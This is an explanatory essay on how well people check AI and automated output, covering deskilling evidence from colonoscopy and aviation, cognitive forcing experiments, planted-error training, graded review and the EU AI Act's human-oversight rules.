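Investigators start with a failure and work backwards, so they seldom see errors that somebody caught. Suppose AI tools put invented cases into 100,000 draft filings, and lawyers correct 98% of them before filing. Courts then receive 2,000 filings with invented cases. They would receive the same number if only 4,000 drafts contained invented cases and lawyers corrected half. A database of court rulings would look the same either way, so it can't show what share of the errors lawyers catch.

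A successful check can end up on record only because it led to a crash. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber logged 37 other crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode. In one, an operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the lane, and hit a parked car. The operator may have prevented a head-on collision, but the event is on the list because the test car hit the parked car.

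Uber's operators also logged when they took over from the car and whether the situation had been hazardous. Records like these are better evidence of how well people supervise automation than a list of crashes, because they include successes. They would still omit any hazard that the operator missed and the car happened to avoid.

An incident can also make a common behaviour seem enough to cause harm on its own. The NTSB found that the Tempe operator was looking at her phone and that an attentive person would probably have prevented the death. It could not tell from the crash how often operators looked at their phones without consequence. Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, which suggests that this happened regularly, and a company that counted only crashes would have had no reason to look for it.

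## Does unchecked routine work weaken checking when it matters?

The checking rule treats each output separately. When a social worker leaves routine summaries unread, it counts only the harm from errors in those summaries. If leaving them unread also makes her worse at checking the summary of a visit to a child in danger, the rule underestimates the harm.

### The lost-practice argument

In 1983, Bainbridge explained why industrial operators lose skill when their work is automated. The automatic system takes over the easy part of the job, so they get less practice. After enough time watching the machine, an experienced operator may in effect be a beginner again. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual at a time when they have less.

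Operators can also lose track of what is going on. Those who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly lacks that knowledge, however skilled they are. Similarly, a social worker who hasn't read the last ten summaries about a family may not notice that the eleventh contradicts them.

Lee and colleagues apply the argument to generative AI. They accept that people may not need to think critically about low-stakes tasks, but warn that those who save their critical thinking for high-stakes tasks may lose the ability through lack of practice. They base this warning on Bainbridge and earlier research on skill decay. Their survey did not test this, because they did not measure how well participants could judge an output or whether that ability had declined.

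Lost practice could cancel out the time saved by skipping checks. In the earlier example, leaving 1,000 routine summaries unchecked saved the user a net 34 hours. If the lack of practice lowers the user's chance of finding an error in a contract clause from 80% to 60%, the average loss that remains after checking a clause doubles from 24 minutes to 48. After 85 clauses, the extra losses add up to 34 hours. Someone who handles only five such clauses for every 1,000 summaries would lose 2 hours and still save 32.

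The 20-point fall is an invented figure, and checking summaries may be poor training for checking contracts. Bainbridge argued that people develop knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and getting feedback on the results. Someone who reads a hundred correct summaries gets little feedback on how to recognise a wrong one.

### Lost skill or a habit of accepting

People who skip checks on routine work might miss more errors in important work, either because they can no longer recognise them or because they have got used to accepting the tool's output without checking it. Suppose people who check all their routine work also check 80% of important outputs and recognise 80% of the errors in those, so they catch 64% of the errors in important work. People who skip routine checks might catch only 48%, either because they check only 60% of important outputs or because they recognise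 only 60% of the errors in the outputs they check.

Researchers would need to measure both whether people look for errors and whether they recognise them to distinguish a habit of not checking from a loss of skill. The difference matters because a person can probably drop the habit faster than they can rebuild the skill.

### Colonoscopies in Poland and Norway

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

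The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had an average of 27.6 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 procedures after it. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

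The patients may have changed as well as the doctors. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. Procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients were having the examination. They also had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so they could not tell whether busier doctors had hurried.

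Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had initially been highest, which could happen if those initial rates had been high partly by luck. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

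Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures in the second period, below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. The new patients could have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered both rates, or the doctors could have become less thorough, with the AI making up for part of the loss.

If AI did cause the fall, lost skill is not the most likely reason. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. By the same reasoning, they were unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like. But a doctor who gets used to waiting for the AI's markings might search less thoroughly without them. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that relying on AI may leave doctors less motivated and focused when they work without it.

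Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI. They counted procedures in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. A polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma.

| Procedures in which doctors found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
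|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group was clearly worse after using AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI, which would fit a habit better than a lost skill.

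But the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. Their results are also compatible with a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and the experience they gained between the first and last phases, an average of 17 months apart, could have hidden a loss.

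*Augmentation or erosion?* identified only the Polish study as direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after using it. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors call it hypothesis-generating. But concern has spread beyond colonoscopy. In June 2026, the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published *The Deskilling Effect*, an article on whether AI is eroding clinical competence.

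### What airline pilots retained

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

The 16 pilots' ability to read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, though only two said they at least sometimes practised with the automation fully off. They had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires. When they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

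The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly switching off the warnings that normally report such faults. When the altimeter went wrong, all 16 pilots said something that showed they had noticed. The five who did not compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit all strayed from their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11 who compared them. Checking therefore requires a person to notice that something is wrong, work out which source to believe, and act on it in time.

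A similar pattern appeared in a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe. Pilots who had not flown for four months kept most of their hand-eye skills but got much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight. Checking AI output is more like those mental tasks than like steering a plane.

Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots before they began using automation, or compare them with pilots who had never used it, so they could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost. The simulation was also harder than an ordinary flight because the copilot was told not to point out problems.

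Casner and colleagues asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% of the time when they navigated themselves. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The researchers suggest that the weaker pilots may have fallen out of the habit of following the flight while the computer navigated, and so lost practice. If so, a habit of not checking can lead to a loss of skill. But some pilots may be more prone to distraction, which would make them more likely to daydream and worse at navigating.

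Practice did not clearly help with unusual failures. Pilots who said they practised handling puzzling instrument readings in airline training did no better when instruments failed. Casner and colleagues suggest the training may cover only a few familiar faults.

### Whether the habit carries over

Some users extend their trust from one kind of task to others. Lee and colleagues found that good experiences with AI on simple tasks led people to assume it was competent at those tasks, and that this could make them overestimate it. One participant believed that information from such tools was always true. A user like this might accept an answer on a serious subject because the tool had been right about trivial ones.

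The bonus experiment in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze study suggests that people can adjust when the stakes change, but it doesn't rule out a carry-over from low-stakes work. Participants who started with the low bonus might have checked more when the bonus rose, but still less than if they had started with the high one.

In Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, early success did not clearly change later checking, but the early run lasted only three suggestions and the stakes stayed the same. Someone who has accepted AI summaries every working day for a year may find the habit harder to change than someone who has spent half an hour on mazes.

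A direct test would randomly assign people either to check every item in a long run of low-stakes work or to check as they pleased. Both groups would then get the same high-stakes work with planted errors. If the second group opened the source documents less often, they would have carried over a habit of checking less. If they opened the documents just as often but recognised fewer errors, they would have lost skill or failed to gain it. The high-stakes work would also need to last long enough to show whether any difference disappeared after the first few items.

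### Where the saved effort goes

Skipping routine checks could also improve important work if people spend the saved effort on it. In one of the letters about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this skill reallocation. They suggest that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths might pay more attention to exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

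They also say that the Polish study shows reallocation already happening, but Budzyń and colleagues measured what doctors found, not where they directed their attention. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov argue the opposite, that doctors using AI look for its markings instead of searching systematically for growths. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over the images when AI was assisting. That could mean they searched more efficiently or less thoroughly, but they also mistook more normal tissue for polyps.

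The pilots' results give some reason to doubt that people automatically put saved effort into harder work. Casner and colleagues note that one purpose of cockpit automation is to give pilots more time to follow the progress of the flight. The pilots spent some of that time thinking about unrelated things instead. An employer may also decide how saved time is used, as when a council fills it with extra visits.

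Losing a skill may not matter if nobody still needs it. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in medicine with calculators, and few people would insist that an accountant practise long division. The comparison works best when the tool is almost never wrong or when people can detect its errors without the old skill. An accountant can often see that a total is ten times too large without redoing the sum. A social worker may be able to give up fast note-taking, but she still needs to remember what a client said and notice when a summary leaves it out.

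People who learn with AI from the start may differ from those who learned without it. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants depended on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would not have. The Polish doctors and the airline pilots had also learned to do the work themselves, so their results are weak evidence about people who never have.

The evidence on trainees is more encouraging, though limited. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied six doctors and found that training with AI improved the quality of their later colonoscopies. One participant in Lee and colleagues' survey studied ChatGPT's corrections to his emails and found that his later emails needed fewer corrections.

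Both kinds of AI could show learners what they had missed or got wrong. A tool that writes the whole document may not do this, because the learner has no draft of their own to compare with it. A new social worker who has always used a transcription tool to write her notes may never find out which details she would have left out.

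## What makes people check better?

The Polish colonoscopy results may mean that doctors who get used to an AI's markings search less thoroughly on their own. Designers can try to prevent this by making people work out an answer before they see the AI's, showing better evidence beside the AI's answer, or letting people practise with its failures. Employers and lawmakers can change the rules for review. Researchers have tested some of these measures more thoroughly than others.

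### Thinking before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that makes people think about a problem before they can accept an answer. Medicine and aviation used them before AI designers borrowed the idea. Examples include checklists and a rule that a doctor must consider a second diagnosis before settling on the first.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In one version, participants made their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, and could then change it. In another, the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds, and in the third it appeared only if they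 clicked a button. The researchers compared these with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and with giving no AI help.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI suggestions followed | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right choices when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right choices on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

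In a study of decisions about meals, cognitive forcing, which prompts people to think for themselves before accepting an AI's answer, cut overreliance by a quarter. But when the AI was wrong about a meal, people working without AI still made the right choice nearly twice as often as people who used AI with forcing.

Forcing also barely changed accuracy across all meals. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it, which would cancel most of the gain on meals where the AI was wrong. Forcing is therefore most useful when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

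Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. A 30-second wait on each of 200 items would also add 100 minutes to a working day. Answering first adds little work for a radiologist, who would read the scan anyway. A social worker who had to write her own summary before opening the AI's would have no use for the tool. She could instead note the three most important facts from the visit, which would take a minute and might reveal an omission. The three designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment doesn't show which is best.

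Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing might mainly help people who enjoy effortful thinking. With forcing, the share of wrong suggestions followed fell from 77% to 57% among the half of participants who enjoyed such thinking more, and from 50% to 37% among the other half, though the second drop could be due to chance. But when the AI was wrong, both halves chose the right ingredient much more often with forcing, so it helped both.

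#### Newer tests

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in a study where 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) notes that Green and Chen found in 2019 that people made better decisions when they answered first, but it calls the overall effect unclear. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing may have made automation bias worse.

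Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing on longer work. An AI gave 214 participants a plan and a draft for each of five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed, and a third had to do both. A control group only clicked a button to proceed.

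Participants who looked for assumptions missed fewer errors than those who imagined a failed step, but neither group differed reliably from the control group. Participants found the failed-step exercise more helpful, so an employer who asked staff which they preferred might choose the less effective exercise.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that looking for assumptions reduced overreliance most, but their second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, appears to show the opposite. In that analysis, people who looked for assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback. It also shows people doing better on plans with errors, although the simple averages show them doing worse. A variable coded backwards would explain both contradictions. Until the researchers resolve them, the study is weak evidence for or against forcing.

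Designers can also show only part of the AI's reasoning, so that people have to work out the rest. Partial explanations reduced overreliance in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, where 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. But *AI Watchdog* reports that partial solutions were less effective than complete ones, perhaps because mistakes are easier to see in a complete solution.

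#### Handing the task back

A designer can also return a whole task to the person for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), using a flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions. Participants detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. The researchers then had some of them monitor the engine by hand for 10 minutes before switching the automation back on. Afterward, these participants detected significantly more failures than people whose automation had stayed on. Returning the task only to those who had been monitoring poorly also improved detection.

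Manual work took up 10 of the 90 minutes. An office could do something similar by asking staff to write one summary in 20 themselves. If that took 30 minutes, it would add an average of a minute and a half per summary. Staff would also see what the tool tends to leave out by comparing its version with their own. The experiment covered a single simulated task, so it doesn't establish how often an office should do this.

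### Sources, explanations and stated uncertainty

In the maze studies, explanations reduced overreliance only when they made wrong answers easier to spot, which a language model's fluent explanation may not do.

Kim and colleagues measured the effect of such explanations in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They asked 308 people eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an AI's answer, which was right half the time. The answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both an explanation and links.

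| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Explanation and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy when the AI was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| People's accuracy when the AI was wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| Minutes per question when the AI was wrong | 0.89 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.44 |

An explanation made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Some explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answered yes to the question about Brazil, then gave population figures that put Brazil's share at about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. An explanation is therefore most likely to increase acceptance of a wrong answer when it is coherent and shows no sign of the mistake.

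Sources helped people reject wrong answers but added about half a minute per question. Adding an explanation removed most of this benefit, but when the AI was right, people did better with both than with sources alone. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, sources alone would produce more right answers only if the AI was wrong more than about 43% of the time. Below that error rate, leaving out the explanation makes sense only if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

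The links led to real pages that were mostly accurate, which is not true of every AI's citations. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link.

#### Evidence on the same screen

People may read more evidence when it is easier to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of which it got wrong. Participants could open two evidence documents without leaving the page, then chose to use the verdict or do more research. Nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim.

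All participants saw a percentage showing how certain the AI was. Some also saw an explanation of its verdict, and others saw an explanation of what made it more or less certain.

| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Certainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts used | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Correct verdicts used | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Participants who opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

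People read less of the evidence when they had an explanation, but the differences in how often they relied on wrong verdicts could be due to chance. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily lead to overreliance when people have access to evidence. This is plausible, but every participant had that access, so the experiment cannot show that it prevented overreliance.

The task may also have made people careful. In early trials, participants focused on the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict. This made evaluating the AI the participants' main job, which it rarely is at work.

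#### Uncertainty and warnings

If an AI states how certain it is, people can concentrate on the answers most likely to be wrong, but only if the AI is wrong more often when its stated certainty is low. People respond to stated certainty even when it is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Warren and colleagues' participants used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty, although the researchers had chosen claims so that certainty and correctness varied separately.

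A general warning is easy to add but seems to achieve very little. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where an AI tends to fail were more promising, and improved error-checking in three kinds of task. For example, a notice that a transcription tool confuses speakers when several people talk at once would help a social worker decide which summaries to read. However, somebody has to find these patterns and look for new ones whenever the supplier changes the model.

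Some people won't check an AI's answers, however they are presented. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and they could use other websites as they worked. Some always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did. Whether they checked depended more on their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, than on the answers. Participants were more likely to agree with wrong answers when the chatbot had a warm manner. They earned 10 pence for each question they answered, so they had little financial reason to spend time checking.

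### Practising with failures

Someone who has never seen a tool fail has less reason to look for a failure. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested whether training could change this. Their 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process while an automated aid diagnosed faults. During training, one group only heard that the aid might be wrong, while the other saw it make some wrong diagnoses. The researchers then recorded how much information each person looked at before accepting the aid's advice.

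Participants who had experienced failures in training checked significantly more, but still not enough. Those who later followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked little. Because the sample was small, the study is better evidence that this training increases checking than that it prevents wrong decisions.

The training needs some time and a supply of realistic failures. Its effect may fade as people return to work and repeatedly see the tool succeed.

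#### Planted errors

Airports expose baggage screeners to simulated threats during ordinary work. Software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, and afterwards tells the screener that it was fake. With this technique, known as threat image projection, screeners see threats more often and get immediate feedback. Managers can also measure what share of the fake threats each screener finds, although real ones may be harder to recognise.

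Laboratory experiments support the principle. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to make people miss fewer rare targets, and most failed. Short retraining periods worked when targets were common and observers received full feedback. The benefit lasted when targets became rare again and feedback stopped. Observers missed fewer targets because they became more willing to report one, so they would probably also raise more false alarms.

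Programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed far more planted defects after seeing their earlier results, so feedback may also have helped.

Planting errors would also let an office estimate how often its checks find mistakes, a figure missing from its own records. Suppose a manager plants errors in 20 summaries over a month and the team finds 12 of them. The estimated detection rate is 60%, but with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. At three minutes each, the 20 checks take an hour. The manager also has to remove every planted error before it reaches a real case file, and missing one could harm a client.

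The planted errors need to resemble the errors the tool actually makes. If the manager plants wrong dates but the tool mostly leaves things out, the team could score well and still miss most of the real errors.

### Deciding what to review

Most of these measures take time, so organisations have to decide which outputs to spend it on. The checking rule favours graded review, in which staff check an output more closely if an error in it would do more harm.

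Suppose an office handles 1,000 summaries. In 50 of them, an error would do as much harm as one in the contract clause described earlier, and in the other 950 it would waste an hour. Checking everything takes 50 hours, while graded review, which checks only the 50, takes two and a half. Graded review leaves the office about 32 hours better off, because checking the other 950 takes more time than it saves.

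Graded review depends on somebody recognising the 50 first. The office loses an average of 93 minutes for each one it wrongly treats as routine, or nearly eight hours for five. If we ignore the time spent sorting, graded review still loses less time overall than checking everything until the office misclassifies about 21 of the 50. But this calculation counts harm to a client as lost working time, and an office might reasonably refuse to trade one for the other.

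An office may also misclassify work in the same cases where the AI makes its most dangerous errors. If a summary leaves out a client's violent partner, the visit looks routine, so no one checks the summary. An office can reduce this problem by classifying work using information that does not come from the AI. A council, for example, could require a check for every family with a history of child protection concerns and for every decision that would be hard to reverse. This would still miss the earliest sign of danger in a family with no such history.

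#### Sampling the routine work

Random sampling can reveal problems in work that the office has classified as routine. Suppose staff check 50 randomly chosen routine summaries a month, catch 80% of the errors in them, and investigate if they find three or more in a month. If the tool's error rate stays at 2%, they will investigate needlessly in about 5% of months. If the rate jumps to 10%, they have a 77% chance of noticing in the first month.

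This takes two and a half hours a month. It can show that the tool has become worse, but it doesn't protect most of the clients whose summaries are wrong, because nobody reads those summaries. It would also miss most misclassified cases. If five dangerous summaries were among 955 that the office treated as routine, a monthly sample of 50 would include one only about once every four months.

Staff should not choose the sample themselves. An exercise in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why. Psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to review 82 AI-graded test answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check everything, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about focusing on borderline cases or the AI's weaknesses, which seems sensible. But they also liked focusing on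 tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which may not be where the errors are.

#### Time and approval requests

Setting time aside should help people who know how to find errors but are too busy to look. Kim and colleagues' participants spent about two minutes on a question when they opened a source and one minute when they did not. At that rate, someone who checks the sources for 40 answers a day needs about 40 extra minutes. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, a 30-second limit reduced accuracy both with and without the chatbot.

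Approval fatigue should fall if AI agents ask for permission less often. The programmer described earlier needed 50 minutes to read 200 requests properly. If the agent could list files and do other harmless things without asking, and only 10 requests remained, the programmer could spend a minute on each and still save 40 minutes. A more informative request to delete a database would include its name, whether a backup exists, and why the task requires the deletion.

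Here too, the software has to classify correctly which actions are harmless. If it wrongly treats a deletion as harmless, the programmer will not see a request.

### Requiring oversight by law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and border control, so that people can oversee them effectively. Suppliers must enable these people to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

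These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Knowing about automation bias may do little by itself to make people check better. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message knew that the message alone was not enough. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's participants checked more after experiencing failures than after only hearing that failures were possible. A supplier that takes Article 14 seriously would therefore need to do more than display a warning.

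The Act also requires more oversight when the stakes are higher, so it too depends on classifying uses correctly. It exempts some systems that only perform a narrow procedural task or do preparatory work for a person's assessment. A tool that summarises interviews might qualify, although what it leaves out could change the assessment.

#### Green's objection

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. The evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. Yet having a human reviewer makes a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to adopt, and gives the agency and its supplier someone to blame when it fails.

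Suppose an agency adopts an algorithm because it expects reviewers to catch 900 of the 1,000 wrong recommendations the algorithm will make each year. If reviewers instead follow 64% of the wrong recommendations, as participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study did when they saw the AI's suggestion immediately, 640 wrong decisions will get through rather than 100. The agency might have rejected the algorithm if it had known this.

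Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then be able to review the justification and evidence.

One reply is that poor oversight can be a reason to improve the conditions for it. According to Faas and colleagues, Sterz and colleagues argue that overseers are effective only if they can intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, control their own conduct, and intend to do the job properly. The operator in Tempe had working brakes and a clear view of the road, but she was not watching it. Attention is harder to require by law than a stop button, but laws can also require employers to provide training and enough time.

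Human review can also be useful when reviewers catch few errors on their own. Someone who has been wrongly refused a benefit may know exactly which fact the algorithm got wrong, and needs a person with the authority to reverse the decision. Organisations can also still be blamed for an automated system's errors. Blanchard and colleagues describe a case where a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

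These replies do not help an agency that relies on reviewers to catch errors but does not measure how many they catch. Before adopting a system, the agency could measure this in a trial with planted errors and the workload reviewers would actually have. Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.
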